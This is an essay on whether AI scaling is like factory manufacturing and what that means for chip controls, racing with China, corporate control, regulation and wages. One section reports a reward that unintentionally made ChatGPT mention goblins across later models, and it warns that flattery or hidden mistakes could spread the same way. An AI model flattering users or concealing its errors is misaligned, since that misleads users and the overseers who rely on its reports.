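Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, compares data centres to factories. His keynote in March 2026 opened with a video whose narrator said, "This is how intelligence is made" (NVIDIA (2026)). Huang told the audience that a data centre used to store files and now produces tokens, which he called a new commodity. A data centre's electricity supply is fixed, so its revenue depends on how many tokens it makes per watt. Nvidia's web page *AI Factories* describes such buildings as "built to manufacture intelligence".

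Huang sells the hardware. If tokens are a commodity, the cheapest producer wins, and a company needs the newest chips to be the cheapest. He said he saw at least $1 trillion of demand for Nvidia's systems through 2027. Quartz (2026) summed up his pitch as an AI economy with Nvidia "selling the factory floor". Altman and Amodei sell access to models, and they must raise the money for a model long before anyone can use it. An investor who hears progress described as a recipe or a logarithm will worry less that the model will be bad.

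### A logarithm of what?

If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion would add as much as going from $100 million to $1 billion. Altman wrote that the gains appear to continue however much a company spends, and cited the accuracy of scaling laws over many orders of magnitude.

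Scaling laws predict loss, though, and somebody has to decide how to convert loss into intelligence. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about 50 times the compute halves a model's distance from the floor. The first fiftyfold increase therefore removes half of the original distance, the next removes a quarter and the one after that an eighth. Measured this way, equal multiplications of compute bring smaller and smaller gains. But someone who counts halvings gets exactly one each time. In symbols, if the distance is c/R^a, where R is the resources, then

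−log(distance) = a log R − log c,

which is Altman's logarithm. His equation is about right if intelligence means the number of halvings and wrong if it means the loss, and no measurement of loss can settle which of them it should mean.

If each extra unit of intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, its value has to grow at least tenfold too, or spending will grow faster than the returns. Altman wrote that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. The case for investing depends more on this claim about value than on any other in his essay, but he gave no figures for it.

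### What has to work before scale helps

Beren Millidge, a researcher who has trained AI models, argued in "Scaling is Subtler than it Seems" (August 2026) that most attempts to scale fail. He said that making a model bigger helps only if the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure already work. He warned that much of the essay was intuition from practice.

The objective is the score that training is meant to improve. Predicting the next token is a very good objective because it is hard to score well on through shortcuts, and almost any knowledge helps predict some token. A network that only has to label photographs may do well by using the grass in the background to identify cows, and then it gains little from learning what a cow looks like. Another method trains one network to generate fake pictures and a second to detect them, but training can break down when either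 network becomes much better than the other.

Scaling works only if the data contains patterns at every level of difficulty. If the text is too simple, a small model learns all of it and a larger one has nothing more to learn, while text that is too random can't teach a model of any size. Large collections of ordinary writing seem to have about the right mixture, though nobody fully understands why.

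The data also has to teach what the lab wants the model to learn, and much of ordinary web text doesn't. A model trained on it will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip before it learns much advanced mathematics. If proofs make up one token in 100,000, a lab that raises their share to one in 1,000 gives its model as many proof tokens in one trillion tokens of training as it would otherwise get in 100 trillion. In the quanta theory, the model then learns proofs earlier relative to other skills.

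This is probably where most of the recent gains in mathematics, programming and other valued skills have come from. Millidge thinks it explains why tiny models now beat enormous ones from a few years ago, although he suspects that labs also choose text that resembles the tests. Patel and Han's experiments with small models support this explanation, since better text gave a larger gain than better designs. Qureshi had reached the same view by 2024 ("It's the dataset, stupid"), but it is in some tension with his point about the graduate student, who would also need the dataset.

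Average loss is a poor guide to choosing this text. Good models often predict a difficult proof more accurately than a stranger's blog, because the proof follows a logic while the blog may include unpredictable details, such as a friend's name. For the rarest skills, such as finding unknown security flaws, hardly any text exists, so labs pay specialists to do the work and write down their reasoning, or they generate examples with other models. Manufacturing intelligence therefore depends partly on expert labour.

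An architecture must be able to express the patterns in the data and keep the values it computes from growing or shrinking too much. A signal passes through a network's layers in sequence, so small changes compound. If each of 100 layers enlarges the signal by 10 per cent, it ends up about 14,000 times as large, and if each shrinks it by 10 per cent, less than a thirty-thousandth of it remains. In either case the model stops learning. Researchers needed years to find remedies, such as shortcuts that carry the signal past each layer, and depth still causes difficulties. Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 126 layers, while the more recent DeepSeek-V4 has 61.

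The simplest kind of optimiser doesn't work well for very large models. Even a good one needs the right settings, which change as the model grows. A lab can try dozens of learning rates on a small model, but doing so on a large one would take too much compute, so it needs a reliable rule for carrying the settings over. Kaplan and colleagues' misleading advice on model size came partly from getting such details wrong.

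Infrastructure means the chips, the networks between them and the software that keeps them working together. Millidge considers it the hardest part in practice, now that researchers have largely solved the other four. His example is a programming mistake that leaks a little information about the next token into the model's input. A small model lacks the capacity to exploit the leak, so the tests look normal. A large model learns to use it, leaving the lab with a collapse it can't explain. The small experiments that labs run to save money can therefore miss faults that appear only in the expensive run.

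Someone who accepts the manufacturing argument can also accept all five items on this list, because they are engineering problems. A process can be difficult and still count as manufacturing. Chips are manufactured, and according to Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think*, a leading chip takes thousands of steps, each precise to the nanometre.

### Meta buys the ingredients

Meta has tested the argument at great expense. It had chips, data and a research group at least a decade old, and its Llama 3 models were well received, but Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, asked Bosworth why compute and great researchers hadn't been enough. Bosworth said "great data" was also needed, and then blamed planning. To make Llama 3 as good as possible, Meta had, without realising it, used up the longer-term research meant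 for later models. It was then behind on reasoning and on mixture-of-experts designs.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending more. The company invested $14.3 billion in the data firm Scale AI, made its founder, Alexandr Wang, head of AI, and hired an expensive new team. In March 2026 the team's first big model still trailed Google's four-month-old Gemini 3.0, and Meta's AI leaders discussed licensing Gemini, according to The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, thought Meta lacked the "subtle art of post-training", the stage that shapes how a model behaves, and doubted that any amount of money would buy it. Wang said in June that money wasn't the barrier to catching up and that Meta needed to keep scaling data, compute and research (Observer's *Alexandr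 Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026)), though these also cost money.

In October, Meta released Muse Wonder. The journalist Liu (2026) reported in *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* that its larger version scored 56 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. Meta was back near the front after fourteen months of rebuilding, which supports the manufacturing argument more than Williams's doubts. But some early users found the model much worse at programming than its scores suggested, and if they were right, the support is weaker. Llama 4's scores had also overstated its ability, because Meta had tuned special versions for the tests.

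In Zuckerberg's own account, building Meta's models sounds much less certain than ordering a factory. He recalled preparing to write a cheque for $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models, and asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" (Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*). Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Meta could have used scaling laws to forecast its next model's loss, but it had no formula for predicting how that model would compare with its rivals' releases that month.

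A company can use published methods to make something like last year's best model. To match this year's, it needs methods that its competitors have kept secret and that few people know. The entrepreneur Naveen Rao has estimated that "only a couple hundred people in the world" can train a leading model, as quoted in The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control earth's future. What do they want?*. Meta hired some of them, so money can buy this expertise to some extent. But despite its wealth, Meta took more than a year to make up for the research it had neglected before Llama 4.

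### Grown, not built

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei also quoted his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a metaphor that fits badly with a chemical recipe. A lab chooses the architecture, the kind of data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis, but it doesn't design the mechanisms that develop inside the model during training. Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, whereas a model's makers usually can't say exactly why it picks one word over another.

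They can therefore forecast a model's average error and still be surprised by its behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit grew in later models and was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

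The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to make the Nerdy personality playful. In 76 per cent of the datasets the company checked, the reward scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The company had applied it only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then went into the training data for later models. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and still produced the goblin mentions. The company had to add an instruction telling its coding assistant not to mention goblins.

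A manufacturer can usually trace a fault to one machine and repair it. OpenAI did trace this fault, but by then the next product already had it. The goblins were harmless and easy to spot. A tendency to flatter users or hide mistakes could spread the same way and be much harder to find by counting words.

Something that is grown can still be made industrially. Brewers don't design yeast, but they sell beer of consistent quality by controlling the conditions, testing each batch and throwing away the bad ones. AI companies similarly test a finished model before release, but it is harder to know what to test for in a model than in a drink. People use chatbots for law, medicine, programming and consolation, and no set of tests covers everything they will ask.

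### Is there an amount of intelligence?

The manufacturing argument also assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be produced in larger amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified this assumption. He relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that amounts of a quantity must add together as well as rank from less to more. Length has this structure, since two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres, but two average pupils don't add up to a genius. Michell complained that psychologists had built instruments for assigning numbers to intelligence without first finding out whether it had this structure.

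An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference group. Someone with a score of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with 70, because the scale has no zero and nobody has defined "twice". Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz (8), corundum (9) and diamond (10) are one step apart on that scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

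This is a serious problem for Altman's equation. "Linearly increasing intelligence" has a meaning only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and the size of the steps depends on whether we measure loss or halvings. Taking the logarithm of a score doesn't change how models rank, but it can turn shrinking gains into steady ones.

Brock accepts that there is a serious reply, which the psychologist Charles Spearman supplied in 1904. Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the rest, and concluded that all intellectual activity shares a common function. Similarly, AI models that lead in mathematics are usually good at programming and science too, which is why Epoch AI can summarise dozens of benchmarks with one number and still predict individual scores fairly well.

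Correlated scores are a good reason to think that "more capable" means something across many tasks. They don't show that capability comes in amounts. Different hardness tests would also rank minerals similarly, but agreement on the order doesn't establish how much harder one mineral is than another. Nor do correlated scores show that a single ability underlies performance on all the tasks. Newer models may be better at both algebra and law because they were trained with more compute and better text for both. The correlation is also incomplete. Epoch found that two models that were level on its index finished 17 points apart on its own work.

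A business doesn't need to settle any of this, because its customers pay for finished tasks. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work", and an agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits. Brock calls this a category mistake. A translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation pushes down her rates. He is right that intelligence and economic value are different things, but the commercial argument doesn't depend on equating them. If ten times the compute reliably produces a model that can do more of what employers pay for, they will buy it whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

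### What $100,000 bought

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours and at a cost of roughly $100,000 in usage fees. Digital signatures prove that a message or website is genuine, and HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

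Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Several copies of Mythos read the literature and ran experiments. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as the designers intended. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, points out that HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency, so longer keys leave little reason to use it.

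The $100,000 doesn't include pay for the Anthropic researcher who worked with the model for a week. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Even at a salary of $1 million a year, a week's pay would be about $20,000, which would raise the total to only about $120,000.

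Some results can cost more to check. A program can test the HAWK attack by running it, but Anthropic's other main result, an attack on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher, was far too slow to run. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, also for roughly $100,000, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic estimated the human work, including writing the paper, at several hundred hours. At $200 an hour, 300 hours would add $60,000.

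The largest cost left out is training. Anthropic did not say how much it spent training Mythos, and the usage fees may already recover part of that. If training cost $1 billion, spreading it over 10,000 jobs of this size would add $100,000 to the cost of each. Spreading it over a million jobs would add $1,000. As with factory goods, the cost of each job depends on how many are sold.

The fee also doesn't cover the published mathematics that the model drew on. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* describes the HAWK attack as an extension of well-known tools "lying around", with no fundamentally new mathematics. The result is therefore less surprising but about as useful, since the human reviewers had had access to the same tools for two years.

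A customer also couldn't expect to break another cipher by spending another $100,000. The first runs on AES ended with a report that there was nothing easy to find, and the model made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. It went on to generate a billion tokens. In Huang's factory, the tokens from the failed runs would also count as output and sell for the same price. Anthropic's other searches produced very large gains against weakened versions of two ciphers, but gains of less than tenfold against a third cipher and two hash functions (which turn data into short fingerprints). Anthropic didn't publish the cost of any of these searches.

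## Who gains power when intelligence can be manufactured?

A government that could buy attacks like the one on HAWK for $100,000 each would want many of them, and would want its rivals to have none. Officials, executives and forecasters have therefore drawn strategic conclusions from the scaling laws. Only some of these conclusions depend on the laws themselves; the rest would follow from any technology this powerful.

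### Does control of chips mean control of AI?

The case for restricting chip sales depends on three premises: more compute makes better models, a government can control where chips go, and a country short of chips can't make up for them in some other way. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China on roughly this reasoning.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with results similar to o1's, and reported that training R1's base model had cost about $6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress, because its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips.

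Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in his essay on DeepSeek. He thought the company's costs were in line with the existing trend, and that cheaper training made the controls more important. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of a passable model that used to cost $1 billion to train and now costs $10 million because of a new method. A country with few chips can now train that model. But a country with $1 billion to spend on chips can use the same method to train a much better one, so Amodei thinks it matters even more to keep a rival from getting those chips.

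This argument depends on the scaling law. Under a power law, multiplying everyone's effective compute by a hundred doesn't change the ratio between two countries' distances from the loss floor. If the curve went flat at some scale, chips beyond that point wouldn't improve the model, and the country with fewer chips would catch up. But even under a power law, the absolute gap in loss shrinks as both countries approach the floor. So whether the stakes rise depends on whether Amodei is also right that the smartest model is worth far more than the next smartest, which loss curves can't establish.

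Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, but labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with more compute can test more ideas. It could copy its rivals' methods, but they can copy too, and even a lab that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own. Its best chance is distillation, training on answers written by a stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a gap of several times in compute, but probably not ten times.

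Chinese companies distil American AI models on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic found five of these companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, concluded that chip controls cannot preserve a strategic lead because of distillation.

The leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports an estimate by the Washington think tank IFP that this alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. That is just over three months for each doubling of compute. IFP also estimated that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover half of the lead. The scaling law helps to explain why such a large advantage in compute gives such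 a short lead. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 16 times the compute closes only about 40 per cent of the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss that scaling can reach.

Chip controls restrict the use of open-weight models even less, because anyone can download their parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Its lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

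Three months is near the low end of the estimates. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for labs to tune their models to. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

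Nobody can recall model parameters that people have already downloaded, but running the model still takes chips. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, compared chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it can't make it cheaply or in large numbers. Chip controls therefore do more to limit how many copies of a good model a country can run than to keep it from having one. This version of the argument doesn't depend on the scaling laws for training continuing to hold.

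Governments have also struggled to control where chips go. Amodei argued that a country could hide a $1 billion purchase but could hardly hide a $100 billion one, and that a million chips would be hard to smuggle. But by Heim's account, Huawei obtained about three million chip dies by ordering them from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, enough to match the computing power of about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. More recently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said that Moonshot had trained an earlier model, Kimi K3, on banned American chips in Thailand.

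The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that Chinese companies still pay about 60 per cent more for compute than they would without the controls. The US Department of Commerce has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the tighter rules and stronger defences against distillation could lengthen China's lag to nine months.

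In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China got millions of chips, both China and the United States would have it, and if not, only the United States and its allies would. Nobody has built AI that good yet, so the forecast is still open, but the present situation doesn't fit either outcome very well. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China has a small fraction of the compute, and its best models are about six months behind.

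### Must rivals race?

Six months is short enough to alarm anyone who thinks the first country to build very powerful AI will stay ahead for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for urgency in "Situational Awareness", a long essay published in June 2024. He thought general AI was plausible by 2027 if existing trends continued. Training compute was growing about threefold a year, and better methods were multiplying its effect by about three again, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. With further gains from teaching models to reason and use tools, he expected another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and models could then do the work of AI researchers. He concluded that the United States had to keep a healthy lead over China, and he expected the government to take charge of building general AI by 2027 or 2028.

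Two and a half years later, Aschenbrenner's trend lines look sound. Training compute has grown fivefold a year by Epoch AI's figures, faster than he assumed. Progress in methods is too uncertain to check against his forecast. Reinforcement learning supplied much of the improvement after GPT-4.5 disappointed, and he had allowed for gains of that kind. Models can't yet do the work of AI researchers, though his forecast has a year left to run. The government project he predicted hasn't appeared either, and the White House has relied on a voluntary accord with the companies.

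Aschenbrenner's lines show how inputs grow over time, so they are forecasts of spending and invention more than scaling laws. Even a government that knew exactly when powerful AI would arrive still wouldn't know whether being first by six months matters. Amodei argued in his DeepSeek essay that a temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI can eventually help build smarter AI. That depends on the feedback from AI research being strong enough to sustain itself, and published estimates disagree on whether it is.

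Countries also race without any forecast. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, though nobody yet knew how to build one. The weapon would be terribly powerful and the Soviet Union might get it first, which was reason enough. The argument for racing depends on a powerful technology and a rival who won't stop, and the scaling laws mainly add an estimate of when the technology will arrive.

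But the rival's pace may depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort. They distil American models, buy training data months later at a lower price, and avoid methods that American labs have found useless. Suppose following in this way saves them six months. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change.

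A limit on compute would set the United States back more, but still less than most people expect. By IFP's conversion, American labs that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. The estimate is based on past progress, so it could be wrong if AI starts doing most of the research, because a lab with more chips could then run more AI researchers. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that China would easily overtake the United States at its present speed.

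Most people in Washington don't reason from such numbers. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should therefore keep their lead as large as possible. Unless a government decides how large a lead is enough, it can accept this argument and still never slow down.

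Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have advised governments to keep their options open. Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well so far, but a government that relies entirely on it also has to be right about what China will do and whether anyone can control the AI that wins the race. The accuracy of the trend lines on his graph is not evidence about either question.

### A few companies, and seven founders

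An academic grant could have paid for the models on which Amodei first measured the scaling trends. Leading models now cost about a hundred thousand times as much, and universities no longer train them. Even Marin's largest Delphi model used only about a five-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI lists for Grok 4. Paying for one big training run wouldn't close the gap, because a lab needs even more compute for the experiments that come before it. The lab also has to pay researchers, and Epoch AI reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic tend to earn around $350,000 a year.

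University researchers can still do a lot. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers can also download models like Kimi and study how they work internally. But unless a company gives them access, they can't watch a leading model being trained or test the company's account of how it behaves before release.

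The best models are expensive to train because of the power law, so the claim that AI concentrates power in a few companies depends on it. If anyone could train the best model for the price of a car, thousands of companies would make one. But the power law also helps companies that are behind. A leader that spends ten times as much gets a model that is only somewhat better, which is partly why Meta could return to the front after fourteen months of rebuilding. Free open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge for models more than a few months old. So far, scaling has produced a handful of powerful companies rather than a single one.

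Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale shows who controls one of those companies. According to Fortune, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the choice of directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. It lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board, so people who bought shares in November got almost no say.

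There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because ordinary shareholders may object if a company delays a profitable model for safety, and the trust gives some people without a stake in the profits some power over the board. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to correct the founders if they are wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use powerful AI to dominate the world, and also warns of extreme concentration of wealth.

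Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the objection more personal. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He didn't think the industry should police itself, or that Amodei should have so much power over the pace of AI development. This objection doesn't depend on scaling curves. Founders controlled large technology companies through special shares long before language models, and the arrangement matters more for AI only because AI may be so powerful.

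### Can anyone inspect the factory?

If intelligence is made in something like a factory, governments might regulate its production as they regulate factories. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity, all of which are hard to hide. An inspector can also use the number of chips to make a rough estimate of the most computation a company could have used to train a model. A hundred thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete about 3 × 10^26 operations in ninety days.

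Some laws already use counts of training operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. A developer can use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate before training whether a model will exceed either limit. Chinchilla would be far below both limits, and Grok 4 is above both.

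A threshold of this kind depends on the scaling law because it uses the number of operations as a proxy for ability. Better methods weaken that connection. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, it drops to a sixty-fourth in three years. A model equal to one that took 10^25 operations would then take about 1.6 × 10^23 and fall below the threshold. Distillation lowers the figure further. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to deal with more and more small developers, most of them harmless. The operation count is most useful for deciding which developers to look at first.

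Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, has asked how anyone would govern a factory that makes everything. An inspector at a chemical plant knows which tanks are dangerous, but the model that broke HAWK can also translate a menu, and counting computing operations doesn't distinguish the two uses. Most recent proposals therefore rely on testing finished models and putting inspectors inside the companies.

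Amodei's own proposals have grown quickly. In June he called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he promised to embed outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and asked for limits on the pace of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for a law, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one.

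He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research carries on in the meantime. The waiting periods do more, if companies keep to them throughout the period when AI is taking over the research:

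| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. But the contrast makes sense, because researchers and their AI assistants can keep working when one run is postponed, while a waiting period slows every cycle of the loop. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies spend on AI research, and a pause as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,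 Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the offer of 14 days.

Outsiders also have no way to confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This weakens the idea that industrial production is easy to monitor. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but from outside, chips training a new model look much like chips answering customers. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, and they would be useful even if nobody had found a scaling law.

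Transformer's article "The strongest AI bills yet" describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, during which the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold at the recent rate.

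## What does manufactured intelligence mean for work and for people's standing?

AI could limit what people earn by thinking, and a law on testing AI models would not settle what happens to them. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, and a model can do the same hour's work for $20. An employer who trusts the model won't pay the expert more than $20. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the limit a year later is $5. The expert is as skilled as before, but the price of the skill now depends on chips, electricity and methods, and much less on how many people spent ten years learning it.

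This holds only if the model can do the whole job. Suppose a job takes ten hours and one of them still needs a person, perhaps because a court wants someone to be responsible for the result. The last column gives the hours of human work that clients buy if they keep spending $1,000 in total.

| | Cost of one job | Expert's share | Human hours bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert does everything | $1,000 | 100% | 10 |
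| Machine does nine hours at $20 | $280 | 36% | 3.6 |
| Machine does nine hours at $5 | $145 | 69% | 6.9 |
| Machine does all ten hours at $5 | $50 | 0% | 0 |

When the machine costs $20 an hour, clients buy about a third as much human work as before. At $5 they buy nearly twice as much as at $20, because they can afford more jobs and each job still needs a human for one of its ten hours. If low prices led clients to spend more in total, experts could be busier than before and raise their rates. But once the machine can do that last hour too, nobody has to pay an expert more than $5 an hour.

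*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the same race for a whole economy. If people can always move on to tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise for ever. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), labour was the scarce input in the industrial age, and average earnings from work grew to about 20 times what people need to survive, but nothing guarantees that labour will stay scarce.

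### If machines can do every task

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen in the long run if computers could do every kind of work and the supply of computing kept growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives food and energy production, science and defence as likely examples. He calls other work supplementary, because growth can continue with a fixed amount of it, and suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps his own profession as examples.

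In his model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. An hour of that human work is then worth the compute it saves. If copying what a nurse does takes two units of compute, and each unit could produce $10 of output somewhere else, the nurse earns $20. Leaving out supplementary work, total output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace everybody's work, and A is the output from one unit. Workers receive H/(Q + H) of the total. When Q equals H, they get half. If compute then grows a thousandfold, their share drops to 0.1 per cent, although their pay hasn't changed. Supplementary work pays less than the cost of replacing the person who does it, since otherwise somebody would replace them.

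Restrepo gives no date for this, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, citing an estimate from 2023. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, as the capacity of AI chips sold has recently, it would match eight billion brains between about 2035 and 2040. But a model may need far less or far more compute than a brain to do the same job, and the calculation assumes that somebody has already built AI that can do everything.

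Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before such machines. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy they would stay outside it only if they earned at least as much. But this applies only to the total, so a programmer whose pay depended on a scarce skill can lose most of that pay while a builder gains. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, for which data centres might outbid them. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

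How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and only the methods are missing, a new method can suddenly cut a profession's pay. Chips are scarce now, but the recent advances in mathematics came as suddenly as in Restrepo's second case.

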